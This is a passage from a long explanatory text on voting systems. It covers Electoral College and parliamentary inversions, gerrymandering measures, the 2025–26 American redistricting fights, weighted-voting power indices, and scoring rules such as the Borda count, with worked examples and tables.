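An inversion can occur whenever one candidate needs fewer votes per elector than the other. Geruso and colleagues trace this difference to four features of the system.

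- *Senators*: every state has two senators, and so gets two electors regardless of its size. Wyoming has more than three times as many electors per person as California.
- *Winner-take-all*: votes beyond those needed to carry a state win nothing, and neither do votes for the loser. In 2000 George W. Bush won 50.005 percent of Florida's two-party vote and received all 25 of its electors.
- *Rounding*: the House of Representatives has 435 seats, and no state can have a fraction of one.
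- *Turnout*: the number of electors depends on how many people lived in a state at the last census, including children and non-citizens, while the popular vote counts only those who voted.

Most proposals for reform target the first two. To test them, the economists applied different counting rules to the same simulated votes. When the popular-vote margin was within one point, removing the senators' electors reduced the chance of a modern inversion only from 42.4 to 41.6 percent. It mainly made the two parties' chances of benefiting more equal. The economists then also divided each state's electors in proportion to its vote, and enlarged the House to as many as 10,000 seats so that rounding hardly mattered. Even with all three changes, about 10 percent of elections within one point were inversions.

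A small example shows why. Suppose two states have equal populations and 40 electors each, and divide them exactly in proportion to the vote.

| | Votes for X | Votes for Y | Electors for X | Electors for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, where 40 people vote | 24 | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| State 2, where 80 people vote | 34 | 46 | 17 | 23 |
| Total | 58 | 62 | 41 | 39 |

X wins with fewer votes, even though the example has no electors for senators, no winner-take-all states and no rounding. The first state has one vote cast per elector and the second has two. Real states can differ by nearly as much. In 2016, votes cast equaled 29 percent of the population in Texas and 55 percent in New Hampshire.

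In the late nineteenth century, the number of votes per elector varied between states because of violence and fraud as well as age and citizenship. Black southerners counted fully when Congress allotted electors to the states, but white southerners prevented many of them from voting. In 1888, the votes cast equaled 7 percent of the population in South Carolina, where most people were Black, and 26 percent in Colorado. Each southern elector therefore represented fewer votes, which helped the Democrats, who controlled the South. In the simulations, a Democrat who narrowly lost the popular vote in that period won the presidency about 60 percent of the time. However, the two candidates who actually won the presidency while losing the popular vote in that period were both Republicans.

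The advantage has since moved to the Republicans, who win between 62 and 93 percent of modern inversions, depending on the model. It is less clear which feature of the Electoral College is responsible. In 2019 Geruso told UT Austin News that the main reason was the two electors each state gets for its senators, because small states lean Republican. In the American Economic Association's *Inverted outcomes resulting from the Electoral College system* (2022), he gave more weight to winner-take-all, since Democrats tend to win large states by wide margins and lose them by narrow ones. Yet in the first version of the study, dividing the electors proportionally raised the Republicans' share of inversions from 77 to 95 percent. Because the features interact, removing one does not show how much it contributed on its own.

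Partial reform can also create new inversions, and only a national popular vote rules them out. Miller recounted past elections without the senators' electors. Gore would have won in 2000 by 225 to 211, and Samuel Tilden would have won in 1876. But Grover Cleveland would still have lost in 1888 despite leading the popular vote, and Woodrow Wilson, who won both the popular and the electoral vote in 1916, would have lost the presidency. These recounts assume that nobody would have campaigned or voted differently. Geruso and colleagues found that inversions tended to be somewhat more frequent when they allowed for such changes than when they held the votes fixed.

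### Parliaments

In Britain and Canada, each district elects one member of parliament, and every seat counts the same. Such systems have no equivalent of the extra electors that small states get in the Electoral College, but Miller found that they produce inversions at least as often.

| Election | Party with more votes | Its seats | Party with more seats | Its seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 1951 | Labour, 48.7% | 295 | Conservative, 48.0% | 321 |
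| United Kingdom, February 1974 | Conservative, 37.9% | 297 | Labour, 37.2% | 301 |
| Canada, 1979 | Liberal, 40% | 114 | Progressive Conservative, 36% | 136 |
| Canada, 2019 | Conservative, 34.3% | 121 | Liberal, 33.1% | 157 |
| Canada, 2021 | Conservative, 33.7% | 119 | Liberal, 32.6% | 160 |

(Feix and colleagues print 304 Labour and 296 Conservative seats for 1974, but the numbers in that row add up to 638 in a House of Commons that had 635 members.)

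Canada's 2019 election followed the same pattern as the example of 25 voters in five districts. The Conservatives won about two thirds of the vote in Alberta and Saskatchewan, far more than they needed to take nearly every seat there, while the Liberals won many closer contests in Ontario and Quebec.

Of the five elections, 1951 is the clearest reversal. Two parties had almost all the votes, and the one with fewer won a majority of seats and governed alone. In the other four, no party had a majority of seats, and the party with the most votes had at most 40 percent of the vote. As Borda's complaint about plurality shows, such a lead is weak evidence that most voters preferred that party to its main rival. Many Canadians who voted for the New Democrats in 2019 would presumably have chosen the Liberals over the Conservatives, so the district count may have produced the same government as a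 head-to-head vote, although nothing in the rules made that likely.

An inversion differs from an *inflated majority*, in which the party with the most votes wins a much larger share of the seats than of the votes. In the British election of 2024, Labour won 33.7 percent of the vote and 411 of the 650 seats, or 63 percent. The Conservatives came second in both counts, with 23.7 percent and 121 seats, so the districts exaggerated Labour's lead without reversing it. The same mechanism produces both inversions and inflated majorities. If X had won all five of the small districts by 3 to 2, it would have had 60 percent of the votes and every district. A party whose support is spread evenly can turn a modest lead in votes into a large majority of seats, especially if several rivals divide the remaining votes.

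Whether Labour's victory counts as an inversion depends on which parties it is compared with. Felsenthal and Miller (2015), in *What to Do about Election Inversions under Proportional Representation?*, define the term for coalitions as well as single parties. All the other parties together won about 66 percent of the vote but far fewer seats than Labour, so on that comparison the result was an inversion. But those parties ranged from the Greens to Reform UK and did not stand as a coalition, so their voters were not voting for a joint government.

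## Drawing district lines and weighting districts

Independent commissions drew the boundaries behind Labour's majority in 2024, so no party drew them to its own advantage. In most American states the legislature draws the districts for Congress, and the party in control can choose lines that help it win seats. Drawing districts for party advantage is called *gerrymandering*, after Elbridge Gerry, the governor of Massachusetts who in 1812 signed a map with a district shaped like a salamander. A district count can also give districts unequal weights, and a district's weight can be a poor guide to its voting power.

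### One grid, two maps

A mapmaker can *pack* the other side's voters into a few districts, which that side wins by far more votes than it needs. The mapmaker can also *crack* them, spreading them over many districts where they narrowly lose. In the grid below, each square is one voter. X has 11 supporters and Y has 14.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
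| Row 1 | X | X | X | Y | Y |
| Row 2 | X | X | Y | X | Y |
| Row 3 | X | Y | X | Y | X |
| Row 4 | X | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Row 5 | X | Y | Y | Y | Y |

If each row is a district, X wins the top three rows by 3 to 2 and Y wins the other two by 4 to 1, so X wins the election with 44 percent of the vote. If each column is a district, X wins the first column by 5 to 0 and loses the other four, so Y wins the election. The columns pack five of X's supporters into one district and crack the other six across the remaining four. Both maps consist of straight strips, so checking for odd shapes is not a reliable way to detect a gerrymander.

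Something similar nearly happened in Wisconsin. In November 2026 the Democrats won the State Assembly by 53 seats to 46, and their candidate for governor won by 54 percent to 46. The state had replaced a Republican map two years earlier. Harvard's Election Law Clinic and the Wisconsin group Law Forward applied the 2026 voting patterns to the old borders, and Truthout's *Wisconsin's Former GOP Gerrymandered Maps Would Have Blocked Democratic "Blue Wave"* (2026) reports that the Republicans would have won by 61 seats to 38. Both groups had represented voters who sued over the old map, and their estimate assumes that people would have voted the same way under it. However, the estimate could be too low for the Democrats by as many as 11 seats and they would still not have won a majority.

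### The efficiency gap

The law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos and the political scientist Eric McGhee proposed a measure of packing and cracking in *Partisan Gerrymandering and the Efficiency Gap* (2015). They call a vote *wasted* if it goes to a losing candidate or to a winner who already has enough votes to win. The *efficiency gap* is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by the total number of votes cast.

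In the grid, a candidate needs three votes to win a district. When the rows are districts, Y wastes two votes in each of the top three rows and X wastes none. In each of the bottom two rows, X wastes its one vote and Y wastes one of its four.

| Districts | Votes X wastes | Votes Y wastes | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 2 | 8 | 6/25 = 24% in X's favour |
| Columns | 8 | 2 | 6/25 = 24% in Y's favour |

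The measure is easy to compute, but it has an odd standard of fairness. Suppose the districts are large and have equal turnout, and a party wins a share *V* of the votes and a share *S* of the seats. Each seat takes half a district's votes to win, so the party wastes *V* − *S*/2 and its rival wastes (1 − *V*) − (1 − *S*)/2. Subtracting the party's waste from its rival's gives

efficiency gap = (*S* − ½) − 2(*V* − ½)

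The gap is zero only if the party's lead in seats is twice its lead in votes. By this formula, a party with 60 percent of the votes should have 70 percent of the seats, and if it gets 60 percent of the seats, the gap is 10 points against it. A party with 80 percent of the votes would appear to be the victim of a gerrymander even if it won every seat. The mathematicians Mira Bernstein and Moon Duchin raised objections of this kind in *A Formula Goes to Court* (2017).

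They also objected that a few votes can change the gap sharply when districts are close. If one of X's supporters in the top row switched to Y, Y would win that row, and the gap for the row map would fall from 24 percent to 8 percent, even though the mapmaker's intentions were the same. A large gap in a single election is therefore weak evidence of a gerrymander, though a gap that persists over several elections is harder to attribute to chance.

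### Maps drawn without party data

A large gap can also arise unintentionally. In 2019, Canada's Conservatives won huge majorities in Alberta and Saskatchewan, where their voters were concentrated as if mapmakers had packed them into those districts.

Jowei Chen and Jonathan Rodden looked for the same effect in the United States in *Unintentional Gerrymandering* (2013). Their program started with each precinct, the smallest area that reports votes, as its own district. It merged neighbouring precincts at random until it had the right number of districts, then moved precincts between districts until the populations were nearly equal. It used no information about parties. Chen and Rodden then added up the votes from the 2000 presidential election in each simulated district. In Florida, where George W. Bush and Al Gore had almost tied, Bush won well over half of the districts. Gore's voters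 were concentrated in large cities and in smaller industrial and college towns surrounded by more Republican areas.

Simulated maps therefore give a better baseline than an even split of seats. Even the small grid has 4,006 possible maps with five connected districts of five voters, and a real state has far too many to list. Researchers have a computer draw thousands of maps that meet the legal requirements, such as equal population and connected districts, and count the seats each party would win under each map. If the legislature's map gives the party that drew it more seats than nearly all of the simulated maps do, geography is an unlikely explanation.

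The comparison depends on the rules people choose for the program, such as how compact districts must be and whether counties must stay whole, and those choices can shift the baseline. A map that passes the test can still be far from proportional. In Massachusetts, Duchin and colleagues found elections in which Republicans won about a third of the vote but were spread so evenly that no possible map would have given them even one of the nine seats. Simulations can help show that a mapmaker sought an advantage, but they can't determine whether voters should be at a disadvantage because of where they live.

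### Louisiana v. Callais and the maps of 2025 and 2026

American states normally redraw their districts once a decade, after the census. In the summer of 2025 President Trump urged Republican states to do it early. Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats from new maps in eight states (Texas, Missouri, North Carolina, Ohio, Florida, Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama), according to ABC News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026), an Associated Press report from June. Democrats hoped to gain up to six from new maps in California and Utah. Virginia voters approved a map that could have added four more, but the state's Supreme Court threw it out. PBS's *A state by state guide to the redistricting fight* says this was because legislators had broken the state constitution in putting the map on the ballot. Missouri's map was also thrown out, by the courts according to CBS News' *All the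 House districts that flipped in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), and by voters according to The Downballot's *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet*.

Federal courts could not stop any of this for being partisan, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) that federal judges have no standard for deciding such cases. But Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbids practices that leave minority voters with less opportunity to elect the candidates they want, and courts had used it to require districts with a Black or Hispanic majority.

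The Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) made such cases much harder to win. A federal judge had found that Louisiana's map probably violated Section 2 because only one of its six districts had a Black majority. The state drew a second Black-majority district, and other voters sued, calling the new map a racial gerrymander. On April 29, the justices ruled 6–3 for those voters. They held that Section 2 had never required the second district, so the state did not have a good enough reason to use race in drawing it.

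Under the ruling, a state violates Section 2 only if the evidence supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Challengers usually offer an alternative map to show what the state could have done. They may no longer use race to draw it, and the map must meet all of the state's lawful aims, including any partisan ones, as well as the state's own map does. Challengers must also show that racial differences in voting are not just party differences.

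Justice Alito's opinion relies on the same reasoning as the simulations. If a state's own criteria produce many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason, a court may infer a racial motive. But a baseline that includes the legislature's partisan aims cannot reveal a partisan gerrymander. Where most Black voters are Democrats, a map that cracks Democrats also cracks Black voters, and the legislature can defend the map as partisan. The majority answers that the Constitution forbids only intentional racial discrimination, and that plaintiffs had been presenting partisan complaints as racial ones to get around *Rucho*. The law professor Pamela Karlan, however, argues in *Bang, Bang, Bang* (2026) that the decision kills off the Voting Rights Act.

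The ruling took effect at once. Louisiana's governor suspended the primaries for the state's House seats after early voting had begun, according to News From The States (2026).

### Votes and seats in November 2026

One way to measure the new national map is to rank the 435 House districts by presidential vote and look at the middle one. The Downballot, which wants Democrats to redraw maps of their own, calculates that Trump won the middle district in 2024 by 3.1 points on the old lines and by 4.5 on those used in 2026. He won the national vote by 1.5 points. If every district shifted by the same amount, Democrats would need to win the national vote by about three points to take half the seats. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) made a similar calculation earlier, in June, and put Trump's margin in the middle district at 4.9 points.

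Democrats won by far more than that, with 56.1 percent of the vote to the Republicans' 42.4 in the provisional totals from King (2026), *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate*. By late November they had at least 258 seats to the Republicans' 173, according to WFTV's *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) reports that they would have 260 if they held their leads in the uncalled races.

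That is about 57 percent of the two-party vote and 60 percent of the seats. The Democrats won more than the 248 seats a proportional split would have given them, but 18 fewer than the 278 they needed for an efficiency gap of zero. Whether the map was generous or unfair to them therefore depends on the measure. The efficiency gap formula also assumes equal turnout in every district, which is never quite true.

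Some commentators concluded that the Republican maps had backfired. A party that wants more seats has to spread its voters more thinly, and a map that loses seats as a result is called a *dummymander*. In the row map, X wins three districts by one vote each, so it would win nothing if one supporter in each changed sides. Republicans drew North Carolina's map to win 11 of its 14 seats, but Democrats won 11 instead, subject to two recounts. CBS News' *Challenges may lie ahead for Republicans after redistricting in Texas backfires* reports that Republicans hoped to go from 25 seats to 30 in Texas but ended with 24.

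Those figures compare 2026 with earlier elections, when Republicans were more popular. A better comparison is with what the 2024 maps would have produced in 2026. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, makes that comparison and concludes that the new maps won Republicans several extra seats. The redrawing helped them in Texas and Florida and may have hurt them in North Carolina, though it could still pay off there later. In a passage quoted by RedState's *The 'Dummymanders Hurt Republicans' Narrative Takes Another Hit* (2026), Rakich calculates that Republicans would have won ten of North Carolina's 14 seats if the Democrats' margin had been five points smaller in every race.

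Nobody can rerun the election on the old lines. Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, also doubts that the maps backfired, but he notes that redrawing may itself have changed the votes. Incumbents had to face voters who didn't know them, and anger at *Callais* may have brought more Black voters to the polls. Some Republican gains were also very narrow. In Tennessee's ninth district, which Trump had carried by 21 points, the Republican won by about one point, according to Hunt (2026), in *Republican gerrymandering worked pretty well in Texas and Florida*.

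### Weights without power

A county or federation can keep its existing units and give the larger ones more votes, instead of drawing districts of equal size. Nassau County, outside New York City, did this on its governing board. In 1964 the six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 of the 115 to pass.

Any two of the three largest members could pass a proposal, since even the smallest pair had 31 + 28 = 59 votes. One large member and all three smaller members together had at most 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56, which was not enough, so the majority of the three largest always decided the result. The member with 21 votes had 18 percent of the total but could never change a decision, and neither could the two members with 2 votes each.

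John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used Nassau as an example in his 1965 paper *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*. His measure of a member's power, now called the *Banzhaf index*, is the fraction of the other members' possible voting combinations in which that member's vote decides the result. On a board of six, the other five can vote in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Each of Nassau's three largest members is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens in 16 of the 32, so each has an index of ½. The three smaller members have an index of zero. Another version divides each member's index by the total for all members, which gives each of the three largest a third of the power.

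When the European Economic Community began in 1958, Luxembourg had a vote on the Council of Ministers that could never change whether a proposal from the Commission passed. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass, so Luxembourg's vote would matter only if the other countries' votes in favor totaled exactly 11. That was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

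### Penrose's square root

The Banzhaf index measures the power of the members. In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, worked out how to equalise the power of the people they represent. Suppose each district has a delegate who votes as the district's majority wishes. A voter's power is then the probability that her vote decides her district multiplied by the probability that her district decides the whole vote, because she changes the final result only if both happen.

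Penrose assumed that everyone votes as if tossing a coin. In a district with *n* voters, where *n* is odd, one voter is decisive if the others split evenly. The probability of that is

C(*n* − 1, (*n* − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ √(2/π*n*)

where C counts the ways to choose half of the other voters. With 10,000 voters the chance is about 0.8 percent, and with 40,000 it is about 0.4 percent. Quadrupling the district only halves each voter's chance of deciding it. To make up for this, the larger district's delegate needs twice as much power as the smaller one's, and in general a delegate's power should be proportional to the square root of the district's population. If there are many districts and none dominates, power is roughly proportional to weight, so the weights should follow the square root too. Weights proportional to population would give voters in large districts too much power. Poland argued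 for square-root weights in the European Union in 2007, without success.

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), the political scientists Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi objected that votes do not behave like coin tosses. If they did, a candidate's share in a state with a million voters would typically be within about 0.05 percentage points of 50%. States often vote for one side by ten points or more, because their voters share an economy, a history and the same candidates. The three checked American and European elections and found far fewer close results in large districts than the coin-toss model predicts.

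Suppose a candidate's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 60 percent, whatever the size of the district. A district of *n* voters then has about 0.2*n* possible vote totals, and the chance of each, including a tie, is about 5/*n*. A voter's chance of deciding her district is now inversely proportional to its population rather than to the square root of its population, so the delegate's power should be proportional to population. Gelman and his colleagues found that real elections were close to this pattern.

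Defenders of Penrose reply that a constitution should last for generations and should not depend on how people vote now. This argument supports ignoring which way districts currently lean, but it gives less support to assuming that neighbours vote independently, because they have not done so in any period with good records. The evidence favours weights close to population. Anyone who gives weights to countries or opinion groups in a vote on an AI system's values will also have to decide how closely those weights should follow population.

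### Whether to have districts at all

A single count of all the votes would avoid gerrymanders and the problem of weights. Supporters of districts think they are worth the trouble because each area gets a representative who knows it and whom its voters can remove. Some unions also need districts in order to form, because small states or countries may refuse to join if a few large ones can outvote them on everything. This is why every American state has two senators. In the Council of the European Union, most decisions need the support of at least 55 percent of the countries, which must together have at least 65 percent of the population.

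Another argument is that a winner should have support in many regions, so that one populous region can't rule the rest. A district count doesn't reliably ensure this, since Lincoln won in 1860 without the South. Nigeria requires regional support directly, by making its president win the most votes nationally and at least a quarter of the vote in two thirds of the states.

The first argument against districts is that they make votes unequal. A vote in a close district may decide who governs, while one in a safe district almost certainly will not, and the party that holds a safe seat may choose its next occupant in a low-turnout primary. Gerrymandering creates more safe seats. The Harvard political scientist Kosuke Imai told Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, that it reduces competition even when the party that drew the map loses seats. Safe seats can change hands in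 a landslide. In the November 2026 landslide, the largest in 50 years, Democrats took an Indiana district that the Republican had won by 18 points two years before, and one in Kentucky that a Republican had won by 26. But voters in such districts have little influence in most elections.

### Several seats in one district

Much of the trouble comes from giving each district only one seat. If a district elects several members in proportion to the vote, parties that don't come first can still win seats. In a district with *M* seats, a party is sure of at least one if it has more than 1/(*M* + 1) of the votes, because *M* other parties cannot each have as many votes. That threshold is half of the votes with one seat, a quarter with three, and a tenth with nine.

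The 25 voters on the grid could form a single district with five seats, so the result would not depend on whether district lines follow rows or columns. One common method, named after the Belgian lawyer Victor D'Hondt, divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the seats to the largest results. Y's 14 votes produce 14, 7 and 4.67, and X's 11 produce 11, 5.5 and 3.67. The five largest of these are 14, 11, 7, 5.5 and 4.67, so Y wins three seats and X two.

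Mapmakers could still influence results somewhat if each district had only a few seats. When two parties compete for three seats, the one with 51 percent of the vote gets two of them, so a party could win two thirds of all the seats by being just ahead everywhere. Districts with more seats reduce this influence but weaken the tie between members and places. The Netherlands in effect treats the whole country as one district of 150 seats, while Germany combines local members with party lists that make the overall result proportional. Proportional systems also tend to produce more parties, which have to form coalitions after the election, and voters have less say over which ones govern together. The United States would need a new act of Congress to try any of this for the House, because a 1967 law requires states to elect their representatives from single-member districts.

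## Counting ranked ballots by points

When all voters elect one winner as a single group, district lines don't matter, but there are still different ways to combine the ballots. A *scoring rule* gives points for each position on a ranked ballot and elects the candidate with the highest total, so the winner can depend on how many points each position is worth.

### Three candidates and one number

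With three candidates, the list has three numbers, for first, second and third place.

- Plurality uses (1, 0, 0).
- *Anti-plurality* uses (1, 1, 0), so the candidate with the fewest last places wins.
- The Borda count uses (2, 1, 0).

Multiplying all the point values by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the order of the totals. Any list of point values for three candidates can therefore be written as (1, *s*, 0), where *s* is the value of a second place and lies between 0 and 1. The value of *s* is 0 under plurality, ½ under the Borda count and 1 under anti-plurality. A candidate's total is the number of first places plus *s* times the number of second places. Plotted against *s*, the total is a straight line that starts at the number of first places and rises by the number of second places as *s* goes from 0 to 1.

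Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, imagines a university department of 11 people choosing its next chair.

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | A |

The totals are 5 for A, 2 + 7*s* for B and 4 + 4*s* for C. A's line is flat because nobody ranks A second. B's line starts lowest and rises fastest. The next table has a row for each point where two lines cross, from left to right.

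| Value of a second place | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 5 | 2 | 4 | A, C, B |
| 1/4 | 5 | 3.75 | 5 | A and C tie, then B |
| 1/3 | 5 | 4.33 | 5.33 | C, A, B |
| 3/7 | 5 | 5 | 5.71 | C, then A and B tie |
| 1/2 (Borda) | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | C, B, A |
| 2/3 | 5 | 6.67 | 6.67 | B and C tie, then A |
| 1 (anti-plurality) | 5 | 9 | 8 | B, C, A |

On the same ballots, A wins if a second place is worth less than a quarter of a first place, C wins if it is worth between a quarter and two thirds, and B wins if it is worth more than two thirds.

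### How many rankings one profile can produce

The department's ballots produce seven rankings, four strict and three with a tie. No profile with three candidates can produce more, because three straight lines cross at most three times. Each crossing is a tie, and the crossings divide the range of *s* into at most four stretches.

In *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile*, Saari showed that with *n* candidates, one profile can produce at most (*n* − 1)(*n* − 1)! different rankings without ties as the point list changes, and that some profiles reach this number. For three candidates the limit is four, or seven if rankings with ties are also counted.

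| Candidates | Possible strict rankings | Most that one profile can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 96 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 3,265,920 |

With ten candidates, a single set of ballots can yield nine tenths of all possible rankings without ties, as well as some with ties, depending on how many points each place is worth. With four or more candidates, some sets of ballots allow every candidate to finish in every place from first to last.

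These are the worst cases. To estimate how often the point list matters, Saari and Maria Tataru considered a large electorate in which all six rankings of three candidates are equally common on average. They found that the ranking depends on the point list 69 percent of the time. One pair of lines crosses in 44 percent of cases, two pairs cross in 19 percent, and all three cross in 6 percent, as they do in the department. Some crossings only swap second and third place, so the winner changes less often than the ranking. The estimate assumes a close race, and it would be lower with a clear favourite.

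### When a candidate drops out

Saari's other department has 30 voters and four applicants for a job.

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | D | C | B |
| 3 | A | C | D | B |
| 5 | B | D | C | A |
| 3 | B | C | D | A |
| 5 | C | D | B | A |
| 2 | C | B | D | A |
| 4 | D | C | B | A |
| 2 | D | B | C | A |

Under plurality, A wins with nine votes, followed by B with eight, C with seven and D with six. Before the department can make its offer, C takes a job elsewhere. Five of C's supporters prefer D and two prefer B, so a new count gives D 11 votes, B ten and A nine, reversing the order of the remaining three. The same reversal happens whichever one or two applicants leave.

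Saari proved that if you choose any ranking, even at random, for every group of two or more candidates, some profile produces all of those rankings when plurality is applied to each group separately. The same is true of nearly every other choice of point lists, but not of the Borda count. On the 30 ballots, the Borda order is D, C, B, A, and it stays the same whoever leaves. A withdrawal can still change the Borda winner, as C's did in the 55-ballot example, but any combination of rankings the Borda count allows can also occur under other point lists. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Voting paradoxes*, plurality allows more than 10⁵⁰ times as many combinations as the Borda count when there are six candidates.

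That large ratio is a poor guide to real elections, because it counts a combination that needs very unusual ballots the same as a common one. Fishburn simulated elections in *Paradoxes of voting* (1974) and concluded that the more extreme reversals, whether from dropping candidates or from changing the point list, are extremely unlikely in practice.

### The case for the Borda count

Unlike plurality and anti-plurality, the Borda count uses every position on the ballot. As the 55 ballots showed, a candidate's Borda total is also the sum of their votes in all the head-to-head contests. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in each contest, so their total is above average and they can never come last. Similarly, a candidate who loses every contest has a below-average total and can never come first. Reward models, which score an AI system's responses, can end up learning much the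 same quantity as the Borda total.

For three candidates, the Borda count is the only point system that always ranks a candidate who beats both others head-to-head above one who loses to both. In a 12-voter example that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics credits to Borda, five voters rank the candidates A, C, B, four rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, B, A. C beats A by 7 to 5 and B by 8 to 4, while A loses to both. Plurality still puts A first and C last. The Borda count puts C first with 15 points, B second with 11 and A last with 10.

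Peyton Young gave the argument an axiomatic form in 1974. As Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, recount, he proved that the Borda count is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- *Neutrality*: the rule treats all candidates alike.
- *Consistency*: if two separate groups vote and some candidates win in both, exactly those candidates win when the groups combine their ballots.
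- *Faithfulness*: if there is only one voter, her first choice wins.
- *Cancellation*: if every head-to-head contest is a tie, all the candidates tie.

These conditions fix the points for three candidates. Young showed in 1975 that a consistent rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike must be a scoring rule, perhaps with further point lists to break ties. If two voters have opposite rankings, A, B, C and C, B, A, every head-to-head contest is 1 to 1, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. A and C have one point each and B has 2*s*, so *s* must be ½. Faithfulness ensures that a first place is worth more than a last.

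Saari built his department of 11 from five pairs of such opposite ballots and one extra ballot that ranks C, B, A. The pairs cancel only under the Borda count, where the extra ballot decides the result. Under any other list of points, the pairs cause all the disagreement in the table.

Opposite ballots also cancel in head-to-head contests, so the cancellation condition is an argument against other point lists but not against Condorcet methods. The consistency condition, which requires that a candidate who wins in every district also win overall, excludes both instant runoff and the usual head-to-head methods without comparing them with the Borda count. Someone who doubts that votes should be points at all has good reason to doubt this condition too, even though it sounds modest.

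### Maskin's weaker independence condition

The economist Eric Maskin reached the same rule from weaker premises. Arrow had required that society's ranking of two candidates depend only on how each voter ranks those two, which is the independence condition in his impossibility theorem. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that this is too strict because it excludes all evidence of how strongly people feel. His *modified independence of irrelevant alternatives* compares two profiles. Suppose that every voter

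1. ranks X and Y in the same order in both profiles, and
2. ranks the same number of other candidates between X and Y in both profiles.

The rule must then rank X and Y the same way in both profiles. Arrow's condition drops the second requirement, so it applies to more pairs of profiles and is harder to meet.

Maskin adds the second requirement because ranking a candidate between two others is evidence that the voter sees a larger gap between those two. An observer who knows nothing about three candidates should expect a voter to see a bigger difference between her first and third choices than between two candidates she ranks next to each other.

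He proved that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition, five others and continuity, which prevents the result from jumping as the shares of voters with each ranking change. The first of the five others is that the rule must work for every possible combination of voters' rankings. Three more are May's conditions for majority rule, extended to more than two candidates. The last is a mild version of Young's consistency, which requires that if several groups voting separately each produce the same strict ranking, the candidate at the top of it also wins when the groups vote together.

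A special case of the proof shows why the points are equally spaced. In this case, every voter ranks the candidates in one of three orders: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B.

1. If a third of the voters hold each ranking, A and B must tie. Otherwise, by symmetry, if A came above B, then B would come above C and C above A.
2. On the first and third of these ballots, A stands directly above B. By Maskin's condition, moving voters between those two cannot affect A against B. They therefore tie whenever a third of the voters hold B, C, A.
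3. Since the rule responds positively, A beats B if more than two thirds of the voters place A directly above B, and loses if fewer do.

Under the Borda count, one voter who ranks B two places above A exactly offsets two voters who each rank A one place above B.

Maskin assumed a continuum of voters rather than a finite number. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result to finite electorates by adding a condition that limits the effect of small changes in voters' preferences. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, needed fewer conditions. With four or more candidates, modified independence and equal treatment of voters and candidates leave only the Borda count, the reversed Borda count and a rule that always produces a tie. Requiring the rule to respect unanimous preferences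 removes the last two. For three candidates, Gendler had already constructed other rules that satisfy all of these conditions in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024).

### Rejected majorities and equal steps

The theorem is only as persuasive as its conditions. The main objection to the Borda count comes from two sets of ranked ballots that Maskin uses to defend it.

| | 45 voters | 55 voters | X | Y | Z |
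|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | X, Y, Z | Y, X, Z | 145 | 155 | 0 |
| Profile 2 | X, Z, Y | Y, X, Z | 145 | 110 | 45 |

In both profiles a majority of 55 voters in 100 puts Y first, but X wins in the second. Maskin answers that the 45 voters who now place Z between X and Y probably care more about the difference between X and Y. They may, but how much more is an assumption. His argument about gaps shows that the difference between first and third place is likely to be larger than that between neighbouring places, but not that it is twice as large. Borda had defended equal steps by arguing that nobody has reason to place a voter's second choice nearer to her first than to her third, which is also an argument from ignorance.

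The spacing can decide the winner here. Suppose each voter's satisfaction runs from 0 for her last choice to 1 for her first, and the 55 would get *s* from X. Total satisfaction is 45 + 55*s* with X and 55 with Y, so X is better only if *s* is above 2/11, or about 0.18. If the 55 dislike X almost as much as Z, which a ranked ballot does not record, the Borda count elects the wrong candidate even by the standard of total satisfaction.

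### Burying a rival

The 45 voters in the second profile may not be voting sincerely. Their true ranking may be X, Y, Z, as in the first profile, where Y beats X by 155 points to 145. If so, they have *buried* Y by moving Z above it. This takes 45 points from Y and none from X, so X wins by 145 to 110. Burying Y would not change the result under plurality, which counts only first choices.

Ranking a strong rival last can also backfire. If a fourth candidate, W, enters and every voter likes W least and Z second least, honest ballots with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points give Y 255 points, X 245 and Z 100. But if both camps rank each other's candidate last, the 45 voters rank X, Z, W, Y and the 55 rank Y, Z, W, X. Z then wins with 200 points against 165 for Y and 135 for X, although every voter prefers both X and Y to Z.

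### Similar candidates

Under plurality, similar candidates hurt each other by dividing their supporters' first choices, which is called *vote splitting*. Maskin illustrates it with invented figures for the 2016 Republican presidential primaries.

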